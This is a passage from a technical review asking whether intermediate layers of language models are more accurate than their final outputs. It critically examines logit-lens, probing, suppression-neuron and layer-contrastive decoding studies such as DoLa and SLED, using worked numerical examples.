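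On QASC, whose questions require combining several facts, the average rank of Qwen3-4B's final choice improves from 2.31 just before layer 25 to 1.04 at layer 25. The standard deviation at layer 25 is 0.20, as it would be if the final choice ranked first on 96 questions and second on the other four. The last 11 layers therefore change the choice on only about 4% of questions, and accuracy rises from 70% to 72%.

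Qwen's accuracy levels off like this on all four datasets. Layer 25 beats the final output only on CommonsenseQA, by 87% to 86%. The average rank of 1.01 implies the two disagree on a single question.

Llama-3.1-8B behaves differently. Its hard decision layer is layer 18 of 32 on three of the datasets, but at that layer the option it finally chooses has an average rank of 1.42 on QASC and 1.97 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model often changes its choice after layer 18, and most of these changes help. The final output is 14 to 17 points more accurate than layer 18 on the three datasets. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that removing the layers after the hard decision layer, about 44% of Llama's, would leave "competitive accuracy", but their figures imply a large loss.

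The final output leads by at least 4 points in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the two readouts are within 3 points of each other in six. In the remaining combination, Llama's earlier layer leads by 9 points on SuperGPQA, probably because of noise.

It is unclear whether the accuracies after the jump are for one layer or several. One caption describes them as averages over every layer from the jump onwards, but another lists the same QASC figures as the accuracy at the jump layer. If they are averages, a single later layer could beat the final output even where the average doesn't. The one-question difference on CommonsenseQA fits the single-layer description better.

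The layer at which accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. When the researchers labelled the QASC options with roman numerals instead of more familiar labels, the final output's lead over Qwen's layer 25 grew from 2 points to 20, so the later layers contribute much more when the labels are unusual.

### Searching every layer

A test that stops at the hard decision layer could miss a peak in accuracy at a later layer. Ma and colleagues searched all the layers of three fine-tuned models, scoring only the candidate answers. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the best logit-lens score came from one of the last three layers and was within half a point of the full-depth score.

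The exception is Llama-3.1-8B's 8.9-point gain on BoolQ, where the full-depth score is suspiciously low. On ARC, the same model gained only 0.4 points.

Accuracy gaps of a percentage point or less may not come from differences between layers. On BoolQ, the best SimLens score for Qwen2.5-7B came from layer 28, the model's last. SimLens should match the full model there because no layers are left to run, but it scored 86.9% while the full model scored 85.9%. The two figures were probably calculated in slightly different ways.

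Mann and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that answer yes/no questions about images. The correct token's average margin was highest at the last layer in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but not in PaliGemma.

Early-exit experiments test whether a model can stop at an earlier layer without losing accuracy. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, let six models stop at any layer whose logits were similar enough to the last layer's. This gives a generous estimate of what early exit could achieve, because a working system couldn't make that comparison without running the last layer.

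On 100 MMLU questions, stopping early never improved accuracy. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 54% to 52%, even though it skipped only 0.18% of its layers, or about one layer every 17 tokens. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B skipped the most layers, 7.3%, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 69%.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that an earlier layer is more truthful. Wei and colleagues chose each similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most 5 points, so the procedure would tend to produce a small loss. The rule also favours layers that resemble the final output, so it would tend to miss a layer that gave a different and better answer.

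### Questions without answer options

Multiple-choice results depend on both finding the answer and choosing its letter. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) avoided the letters by asking four models questions such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The questions cover 2,256 facts and have 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports.

Rana doesn't use a lens. For each answer a, he averages the residual-stream vectors of the training questions to which the model gave that answer, which produces a centroid at each layer:

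c_a = (1 / |Q_a|) · Σ h_q, summed over the questions q in Q_a

Here h_q is the vector for question q, and Q_a is the set of training questions the model answered with a. For a new question about a country, Rana checks which country's centroid is nearest to the question's vector. "Readability" is the share of questions whose nearest centroid matches the answer the model then gives.

In Llama-3.1-8B, readability jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaks at 94%. The other models show a similar jump at a point 62% to 71% of the way through the network. After 90% of the layers, readability is at or within 2 points of its peak in all four models.

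Readability measures agreement with the model's own answer, so if the model wrongly answers "Chile", a vector near Chile's centroid still counts as a success. The point where the curve levels off therefore shows when the answer settles, whether or not the answer is correct.

Llama's answers to open questions become readable at layer 15, while its rankings of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions settle at layer 18. This fits the idea that a model computes the content of an answer before linking it to a letter, although the two studies used different questions and readouts.

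Another of Rana's results looks more like evidence for truthful earlier layers. When he built the centroids from the true answers instead, the nearest one was correct more often than the models' own replies:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | True-answer centroids at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 61% |

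The comparison favors the centroid method, though. That method chooses among 10 to 24 candidates of the right kind and learns from the true answers to the training questions, while the model can name anything. The two columns also don't cover exactly the same questions, because the models' accuracy comes only from the plainest wording.

Rana makes a closer comparison using questions the models got wrong. He calls an error a near miss if the model picks the right answer when given the same question with four options. He then tests whether the right answer's rank distinguishes near misses from other errors, ranking answers either by centroid distance at the layer of the jump or by the final output's probabilities.

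The AUROC was 0.75–0.82 for the centroids and 0.77–0.82 for the final output. The final output did slightly better in three models and slightly worse in Llama-3.2-1B. When a right answer is a close runner-up at the earlier layer, the final probabilities mostly still show it.

Rana also tested whether the model uses the centroids. For wrongly answered questions, he shifted each vector by the difference between the right answer's centroid and the given answer's. Shifting before the jump corrected at most 1% of answers. Shifting after 90% of the layers had run corrected 83–97%, compared with 2–4% for random shifts of the same size. Because the shift requires knowing the right answer, the result shows that the centroids influence the output, but not that the model had the right answer earlier.

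*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similarly early signal in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Probes trained to predict the model's eventual answer to MMLU questions worked from layer 20 through layer 60, with a sharp improvement around layer 20. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the answer became readable more gradually. These results too measure how well the probes match the model's eventual answer, rather than whether that answer is correct.

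### Predicting errors from earlier layers

An intermediate layer may contain signs that the final answer is wrong without containing a better answer. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, looked for such signs in six models on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure how uncertain the readout was and how highly it ranked the token the model eventually produced. They trained a classifier on these features to predict whether the answer was correct.

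The classifier's AUROC was 0.75–0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71–0.94 on MMLU. In every model, features from all the earlier layers together predicted correctness better than the last layer's features alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers can carry more information about whether an answer is right than the last layer does.

But the earlier layers also supplied far more features, so the comparison doesn't show that any single earlier layer is better than the last one. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's lens features, they found no consistent trend with depth. Classifiers trained on the raw vectors did better at later layers. The most important individual features were the last layer's uncertainty and the probability it gave to the chosen token.

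Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not supply a more truthful answer. If it flags the model's choice on a four-option question as wrong, any of the other three options could still be correct.

### Why TruthfulQA might differ

The accuracy figures above come from benchmarks that mostly test knowledge or reasoning. TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, so a layer can score higher just by not favouring them.

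Suppose each of 100 questions has one true answer and four false ones. On 50 of them, the final output repeats a misconception and gets none right, while layer 20's answers are no better than chance, so it gets about 10 right. On the other 50, the final output gets 41 right and layer 20 gets 35. Layer 20 scores higher overall, about 45 to 41, but only because of the questions it got right by chance.

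An experimenter could check for this by looking only at the questions the final output got wrong. Choosing at random among all five answers would be right about 20% of the time, and choosing at random among the four that aren't the misconception would be right 25% of the time. A layer that scored well above 25% would suggest that it had information about the true answer.

In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, although larger models usually do better on other benchmarks. A small model may score well because it hasn't learned a misconception well enough to repeat it, and the same could be true of an early layer. However, the comparison between small models and early layers is only an analogy, and the models tested are now old.

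Newer models are also far too confident on TruthfulQA. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their expected calibration error ranged from 30% to 47% and did not fall steadily with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 30% at 7 billion parameters, 47% at 14 billion, 31% at 32 billion and 46% at 72 billion.

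The paper also gives Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25. The six models scored between 0.35 and 0.48, so a layer that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones could beat them by keeping its confidence near 50%. The models' overconfidence could also give a less confident layer the higher MC2 score, because spreading probability more evenly moves some of it from a strongly favoured false answer to the true ones.

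MC1 is harder to raise this way because it depends only on which answer ranks first. Random guessing would score about 20–25%, roughly half of what Sun reports for the final outputs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (41%) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (48%). Sun's plots also showed that early layers can be less committed and still rank a false answer first.

Sun's own method, CHAIR, trains a classifier on the scores that every layer gives an answer. It raised MC1 to 51% for Llama and 53% for Mistral, so the scores across layers help identify true answers. Some of the gain could come from the benchmark's style, since many of its true answers deny a popular claim and the classifier might learn the pattern of scores that denials produce. But CHAIR also improved accuracy on MMLU, where that shortcut is much less likely.

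A layer that helps on TruthfulQA may not help elsewhere. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a technique that compares the last layer's probabilities with an earlier layer's. With one of its selection rules, six of ten models had a different range of earlier layers for TruthfulQA than for FACTOR, another factuality benchmark. For LLaMA-65B, the range was layers 60 to 79 on TruthfulQA and 2 to 19 on FACTOR. These differences are a reason not to generalise from TruthfulQA, although they don't measure how accurate the earlier layers are on their own.

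Evidence on model size and instruction tuning is mostly indirect. Wei and colleagues found that larger models usually scored higher on a measure that combines the share of layers skipped with similarity to the last layer. They also found that Qwen3-4B's intermediate logits began to resemble the final ones at a later layer in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. A larger difference between layers allows a larger accuracy gap, but either the intermediate or the final layer could be more accurate.

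A more direct clue comes from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who fine-tuned two of their already instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset. In Llama, the final output's average lead over the hard decision layer grew from 9 points to 19, while in Qwen it stayed at about 1 point or less. This kind of training can make Llama's late layers more useful for ordinary questions, but the result doesn't show what would happen on TruthfulQA. That would require scoring the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models layer by layer on TruthfulQA, which no one seems to have done yet.

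### How large the gaps are

The table gives intermediate accuracy minus final accuracy in percentage points, so a positive number means the earlier layer was more accurate. All the results use the logit lens or the same direct decoding.

None of the three studies specified a layer in advance, but an experimenter could have found the hard decision layer on QASC and then tested it on the other datasets. In ten cases, that layer would have been the one the researchers used. An asterisk marks the gaps for those cases, which are equivalent to fixed-layer results if the published accuracies describe a single layer.

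| Study and scoring | Model | Layer | Gaps | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, option letters only | Qwen3-4B | 25 | QASC −2, MMLU-Pro −3*, CommonsenseQA +1*, SuperGPQA −1* | largest improvement in rank |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 (23 for SuperGPQA) | QASC −15, MMLU-Pro −14*, CommonsenseQA −17*, SuperGPQA +9 | same |
| | Granite-3.3-2B | 32 (33 for SuperGPQA) | QASC −16, MMLU-Pro −2*, CommonsenseQA −16*, SuperGPQA −5 | same |
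| | Mistral-7B | 20 | QASC −6, MMLU-Pro −3*, CommonsenseQA −8*, SuperGPQA −4* | same |
| Ma and colleagues, candidate answers only | Llama-3.1-8B | 31, 29 | ARC +0.4, BoolQ +8.9 | highest score |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28, 27 | ARC 0.0, BoolQ +0.4 | highest score |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 35, 34 | ARC −0.5, BoolQ −0.2 | highest score |
| Wei and colleagues, generated answers | six models | varies by token | MMLU −5 to 0 | most layers skipped with a loss of at most 5 points |

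The ten marked gaps average −6.7 points, and the only positive one is the single question on CommonsenseQA. But the hard decision layer is where answers begin to settle, so it may come too early to be the most accurate intermediate layer. A stronger test would use a later layer chosen in advance, such as the third from last, and far more than 100 questions.

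## How late layers can lower a correct answer

False induction heads copy false labels from the prompt, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. Even when the prompt contains nothing false, the last few layers can lower the probability of a correct token. This reduces accuracy only if another token becomes more probable than the correct one.

In the following invented example, the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the probability of "Canberra" always falls from 60% at layer 20 to 35% in the final output.

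| Readout | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "a" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 60% | 25% | 2% | "Canberra" |
| Final output, all tokens more even | 35% | 20% | 8% | "Canberra" |
| Final output, common word raised | 35% | 15% | 40% | "a" |
| Final output, misconception raised | 35% | 45% | 5% | "Sydney" |

When the probabilities only become more even, the answer stays the same. When "Sydney" overtakes "Canberra", the model gives a false answer. When "a" ranks first, the model may go on to write "a planned city", which is true. The answer "a" would still count as wrong under full-vocabulary scoring, but the model would count as right if only the probabilities of the two cities were compared. A graph of the probability of "Canberra" would look the same in all three cases.

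### Suppression neurons

Each layer's MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector, w_out, to the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, its direct effect on the logits is

change in logits = activation × (W_U · w_out)

The product W_U · w_out has one entry per vocabulary token. In a prediction neuron, almost all the entries are close to zero and a few are large and positive, so the neuron raises the logits of a few tokens. In a suppression neuron, the few large entries are negative.

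*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) counts prediction and suppression neurons in five versions of GPT2-medium trained from different random seeds. In all five, prediction neurons become more common after about the halfway point of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end.

The classification depends only on the weights, so it doesn't show whether a neuron lowers right or wrong answers. A neuron that lowers "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth" would help the model name Australia's capital but make it worse at naming the country's largest city.

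*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports the same pattern in Pythia, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It proposes that a model works in four overlapping stages: joining tokens into words and names, building up features of the text, turning those features into predictions, and adjusting the predictions, a stage called residual sharpening. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons in the last layers.

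Lad and colleagues suggest that the suppression neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, reduce the probability of tokens that can't come next, or correct the model's confidence. They removed and swapped whole layers but didn't remove the suppression neurons on their own, so these roles are still hypotheses. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also finds both kinds of neuron in more recent models, including some that run the same block of layers several times.

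"Sharpening" suggests that the model becomes more certain. To check this, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the entropy of each layer's readout, where q_ℓ(v) is the probability of token v at layer ℓ:

entropy at layer ℓ = −Σ_v q_ℓ(v) · log₂ q_ℓ(v)

In some Pythia models, entropy rises again in the final layers, meaning that the probability becomes more spread out across tokens. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the model toning down overconfident predictions, and say it supports earlier reports that late layers can replace a correct token with a wrong one. But higher entropy is little evidence that answers change, because entropy can rise while the same token stays on top. For example, if two tokens go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits.

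*Universal Neurons* describes entropy neurons, which can lower the probability of a correct answer by making the model's output probabilities more even. They increase the scale that the final LayerNorm divides by, which moves the logits closer together. When the researchers forced these neurons to high activations, the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same.

### GPT-2's last layer and frequent words

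Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how a correct answer loses probability in GPT-2 Small. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates to make 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The logit lens shows the country's name becoming prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtaking it at layer 10. By the end of layer 11, the last of the model's 12 layers, both have lost much of their probability.

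Earlier work by Merullo and colleagues missed this drop because they tracked the rank of the correct answer. When the prompt included a solved example, the correct answer stayed first in the final layers, but Lv and colleagues found that its probability still fell.

They attribute the drop to two steps in the last layer. First, most of the attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, which leads some of them to add frequent tokens such as "the" and "and" to the prediction. Second, the MLP moves the prediction towards the average of all the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text.

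To isolate the second step, Lv and colleagues fitted a regression to the MLP's output:

MLP output ≈ b + Σ_i w_i · (output of head i) + w_r · (vector entering the layer)

The intercept, b, is the part that stays the same from prompt to prompt, and it comes from the regression rather than the model's own parameters. If the account is right, b should point away from the correct answer and towards the average token. Lv and colleagues tested this in the plane defined by those two directions. The cosine similarity between b and the predicted direction was 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 Large. The GPT-2 Large result is weak, since a random direction in a plane would match at least that well about 27% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, b closely resembles the average token itself (0.933), but the match in the plane is relatively poor.

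They then tried to undo both steps. Stopping the heads from attending to the first token raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 15.51%, and subtracting b as well raised it to 25.93%.

That is a large gain in probability, but Lv and colleagues don't report how many answers became correct. Without solved examples, GPT-2 tends to continue these prompts with safe, common words such as "not", so the correct capital may rank below those words rather than below false capitals. Subtracting b also couldn't add information about which capital belongs to which country because, apart from normalisation, it changes the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" by the same amount whether the question is about France or Italy.

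Lv and colleagues call their hypothesis about the final MLP "anecdotal" because they had the word frequencies needed to test it only for GPT-2 models. They found that the final MLP also lowers correct answers in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and that subtracting an intercept helps in those models too. But in Llama-2-7B, the last layer's attention heads raised the correct answer. The base model gave the correct capital a final probability of 29.11%, compared with 76.60% for the chat version. Lv and colleagues think instruction tuning may weaken the suppression, but the chat model may simply be more likely to answer with a city's name.

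### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make the stronger claim that models often compute a correct answer and then suppress it. They gave prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" to 12 models, which were base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts with correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while LLaMA models gave all three answers about equally often.

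The internal vectors contained much more information about the count. Linear probes at the last token of the word recovered it with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Datta and colleagues compared token positions in Qwen2.5-3B and found accuracy below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They tested the probes on words that weren't in the training set, so memorisation can't explain the result. But the model may not use the information a probe finds.

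To look for suppression, Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly and used the logit lens to track

gap = P(answer the model gives) − P(correct count)

In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points, and the final attention heads by only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened it by about 4 points, the final attention heads by 9 and the final MLP by 8. The results varied widely between prompts.

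Datta and colleagues describe the LLaMA figure as the final MLP suppressing 7.5% of the correct answer's probability mass. But the gap between the wrong and correct answers' probabilities can also widen because the wrong answer becomes more likely. If the wrong count rises from 30% to 45% and the correct one from 25% to 30%, the gap grows by 10 points even though the correct count has become more likely.

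A bigger problem is that the researchers used only prompts the model answered incorrectly, so the gap between the wrong and correct counts had to be positive by the end, even if the late layers had no tendency to favour wrong counts. For example, if the final MLP strengthens whichever count is ahead, it would widen the gap on these prompts but strengthen the correct count on prompts the model gets right. Repeating the measurement on correctly answered prompts would help show whether the late layers favour wrong counts or just the leading count. The average gaps also don't show whether the correct count ever ranked first in an earlier layer, so it is unclear whether stopping early would improve accuracy.

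Datta and colleagues found some independent evidence of suppression using activation patching, in which they copied activations from one prompt's run into a run on a prompt with a different word or letter. Copying the activations of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model away from the first prompt's correct count. The model favoured the correct count on the test prompts without patching, so a head can lower the model's preference for a correct answer without changing the answer.

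*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a late layer changes the answer. In its failure cases, a single MLP 85–93% of the way through the network makes the wrong number the top prediction. Removing that MLP doesn't always restore the correct number. In one test where the correct count was 10, removing layer 14's contribution changed some answers from "8" to "16" and left others unchanged, but never produced "10". In another test, removing the late contribution moved the output towards the correct answer every time.

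### Why late suppression can be useful

In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model's final output assigns to the token that actually comes next. This loss doesn't reward an intermediate readout for being correct.

The loss can also favour lowering the probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model gives its top token 99%, with the remaining 1% on one alternative, but the top token is right only 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average loss is

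−0.8 · log(0.99) − 0.2 · log(0.01) = 0.93

If a late layer lowers the top token's probability to 80%, the average loss falls to 0.50. Each correct answer the model gives becomes less likely but remains the top token.

A correction like this only has to suit the training text on average, so it may not suit other text. That could help explain why Zhou and colleagues found the final layer best calibrated in English but an earlier layer better calibrated in most other languages. They saw the same pattern in LLaMA-3.1-70B. They attribute it to earlier layers representing different languages more similarly, so that confidence carries over better between languages.

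Late layers also lower the scores of wrong candidates. Lv and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 Small's last two layers that mainly lower the score of the country's name, which makes the model less likely to say that the capital of France is "France". *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons that respond to particular tokens and found that over 80% of them make the model less likely to predict the token they respond to, which works against repetition.

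*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines Pythia models before they have learned to suppress a wrong candidate. The test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". For a period early in training, the models give the repeated name, "John", a higher probability. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general text prediction was still improving.

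At that point, some attention heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive. It gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced this head's parameters in the early model with those from the fully trained one, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same procedure raised accuracy to 89.3% and 81.0%.

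This is good evidence that suppression can make answers more accurate. But the three heads are between about halfway and three quarters of the way through their networks, so the result doesn't directly concern the last layers.

In the fully trained models, the correct name's lead over the repeated one can also shrink without changing many answers. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output with an average value, the lead shrank by 1.59 logits in the largest of the three models, but the correct name still scored higher on 99% of prompts. In the smallest, the lead shrank by 2.66 logits and accuracy was 78%.

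### What an intervention has to show

If suppression causes the accuracy gap between an earlier layer and the final output, removing it should correct wrong final answers, mostly on questions the earlier layer had right. A higher final score isn't enough to show this. Suppose layer 20 answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the final output answers 550, and removing a late MLP raises the final score to 590, closing 80% of the gap. If the model now gets 90 new questions right and 50 others wrong, and layer 20 had only 20 of those 90 right, the removal has mostly done something other than undo suppression.

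The test therefore has to include the questions the model originally answered correctly. The researcher should also choose the component using separate questions, and compare removing it with removing random components of the same kind and size. Halawi and colleagues did most of this for false induction heads, but most of the gap remained after they removed those heads.

What replaces the removed output matters too. Zero may be an unusual value for the model, and an output taken from another prompt may carry an answer of its own. To avoid both problems when testing the copying heads, Dahiya and Blondin used averages from prompts that had no repeated name and shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. They also compared the correct name with a third, unrelated one:

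margin = logit(correct) − max(logit(repeated), logit(unrelated))

This stricter margin rises only if the correct name gains on the stronger of the two competing names. When the copying heads' outputs were replaced, the correct name clearly gained on the repeated name in all four early models tested, but the stricter margin clearly improved in only two.

A pattern across layers can suggest suppression that a direct test doesn't confirm. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), such a pattern suggested that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 were lowering the incorrect answer. Patching the MLPs' outputs one layer at a time had the clearest effects at layers 27, 28 and 31, where the MLPs mainly raised the correct answer.

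## Decoding methods that combine layers

The best-known method that combines layers, DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"), subtracts an earlier layer's readout from the final one. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) assume that factual knowledge enters the prediction late, so a token that gains probability after an earlier layer is more likely to be true. Some other methods add an earlier layer's readout to the final one, which might restore correct answers if late layers sometimes lower their probability.

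### How DoLa picks a token

DoLa goes through these steps for every token the model writes:

1. It reads a probability distribution from each of several candidate layers. Chuang and colleagues divide the network into two to four ranges and use separate questions to choose one. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the ranges are layers 0–15 and 16–31, and only even-numbered layers are candidates. Layer 0 is the token's vector before any layer has processed it.
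2. It selects the candidate layer, M, whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where m is the average of the two distributions p and q:

   JSD(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

3. It excludes every token whose final probability is less than α = 0.1 times that of the top token.
4. It scores each remaining token x by the log ratio of its two probabilities, and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities:

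   score(x) = log q_L(x) − log q_M(x)

In Chuang and colleagues' example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same throughout the network, while that of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the higher layers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Seattle" goes from 40% at layer M to 45% at the last layer, and "Olympia" from 5% to 35%. "Seattle" then scores log(0.45/0.40) = 0.12 and "Olympia" scores log(0.35/0.05) = 1.95, so DoLa gives "Olympia" 86% of their combined probability.

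The cut-off stops DoLa from choosing very unlikely tokens. If the probability of "Tacoma" rose from 0.01% to 1%, its score would be 4.6, the highest of the three. But 1% is below the cut-off of 4.5%, so DoLa would exclude it.

Both layers in this example rank "Seattle" first, so neither would give the right answer alone. DoLa finds it from the change between the two layers.

The same calculation would make overthinking worse. If false demonstrations change a model's prediction from "good" at an earlier layer to "bad" at the last one, DoLa raises the score of "bad" further, because that label gained probability between the two layers. A large divergence shows that the prediction changed after layer M, but not whether it improved.

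Chuang and colleagues chose this measure because LLaMA-7B's predictions for names and dates seemed to keep changing until late in the network, while its predictions for words such as "the" and "was" stabilized much earlier. On a dataset of labelled names, layer 0 differed most from the last layer for 76% of ordinary tokens but 36% of tokens in names. For most of the other name tokens, the layer that differed most was in the upper half of the network.

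### What raises DoLa's TruthfulQA scores

The table gives Chuang and colleagues' multiple-choice scores for normal decoding and then for DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 |

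Only the smallest model improves much on MC1. LLaMA-13B answers about five more of the 817 questions correctly and LLaMA-65B about two more, while LLaMA-33B answers about ten fewer. MC2 scores rise by 13 to 23 points. Flatter probabilities could explain part of that rise, but not the MC3 gains of 10 to 14 points, because MC3 depends only on how the answers rank.

However, the ranking can change for reasons that have little to do with earlier layers. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so one excluded token scored at −∞ would rule out the whole answer. Chuang and colleagues give excluded tokens a score of −1,000 instead. In a short answer, the other tokens' scores add up to far less than 1,000 in magnitude, so an answer with one excluded token still ranks below every answer with none.

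Suppose a true answer has ten tokens. Nine score 1 each, but the tenth scores −1000 because it has 9% of the top token's probability, just under the cut-off. The total is −991, so the true answer loses to a false answer whose six tokens score 0.2 each, for a total of 1.2. If the tenth token had 11% of the top token's probability and also scored 1, the true answer would win by 10 to 1.2.

The number of excluded tokens depends only on the last layer, so the cut-off could change MC3 even if the earlier layer contributed nothing. It might favour true answers or false ones. Applying the cut-off to the final output without subtracting the earlier layer would show how large its effect is, but Chuang and colleagues' comparisons don't include that test.

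They also leave out the final softmax on this benchmark because the scores were higher without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 is 52.2 instead of 63.8, so leaving it out accounts for half of the 23-point MC2 gain. Leaving it out also accounts for about 30% of the MC3 gain.

Leaving out the softmax can favor long answers. Suppose the earlier readout spreads its probability evenly over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens. Subtracting its log-probability then adds 10.4 to every token's score, an increase the softmax would cancel. A ten-token answer with a total log-probability of −20 normally ranks below a six-token answer at −15. With the increase, their scores become 84 and 47, so the longer answer ranks higher.

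Such a bonus could help explain why DoLa works with very different layers. Subtracting only layer 0 produces 88–94% of DoLa's MC2 gain and 67–84% of its MC3 gain in the four models. Layer 0's vector represents only the current token, so it can't contain an early answer to the question. At the other extreme, always subtracting layer 30 of LLaMA-7B scores higher than the full method on all three measures, including 40.0 on MC3.

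Tests on generated text avoid the problem of adding up scores. DoLa raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.8.

Chuang and colleagues score written answers to TruthfulQA by multiplying the share that are truthful by the share that are informative. Their decoding method raised this score by 12 to 17 points. In LLaMA-33B, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score still rose because the model replied "I have no comment" to 8% of questions instead of 38%.

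### SLED

Self Logits Evolution Decoding (*SLED*; Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) compares the last layer with all the earlier ones. It adjusts the final logits towards an estimate of the true next token, rather than replacing them. It considers only the k tokens with the highest final logits and sets the logits of the rest to a very low value, such as −1000.

Let z_n be the logits at layer n and P_n the probabilities they give. Let e_i be the distribution that gives token i all the probability. For each layer and token, SLED computes

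w_i(n) = max(0, cos(z_L − z_n, e_i − P_n))²

This weight is high if the logits changed between layer n and the last layer in roughly the way that would make token i certain. SLED adds up each token's weights over the layers and divides by the total for all k tokens, which gives an estimated probability m_i. With p_i for the token's final probability, and a temperature of 1, the update is

new logit of i = z_i − rate × (p_i − m_i)

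Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, describe SLED as a weighted average of the layers' distributions. In their example, a customer buys six toys at 10 tokens each and gets 10% off. A model may write "6 x 10 = 60" because "A x B = C" is a common pattern. They write that many intermediate layers predict a second "x" after "6 x 10". SLED raises the probability of that "x", which leads to "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

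Unlike an average, the formula can rank one token above another even when every layer ranks them in the opposite order. Suppose the only candidates are "=" and "x", and the only earlier layer gives them logits of 8 and 5. The final logits are 9 and 8.5. Because the logit of "x" has risen more, SLED gives it an estimated probability of 1. With a rate of 1, the new logits are 8.4 for "=" and 9.1 for "x", so SLED picks "x", although both layers rank "=" first.

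Now suppose the earlier layer had the right answer, with scores of 5 for "=" and 8 for "x". The score for "=" rises more by the final layer, so SLED raises it to 9.4 and lowers "x" to 8.1. This moves the model further from the right answer, whereas averaging the layers would move it back.

Zhang and colleagues report gains on nearly every measure. In FACTOR, the first benchmark in the table, a model must choose the true continuation of a passage from four options.

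| Model | FACTOR | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
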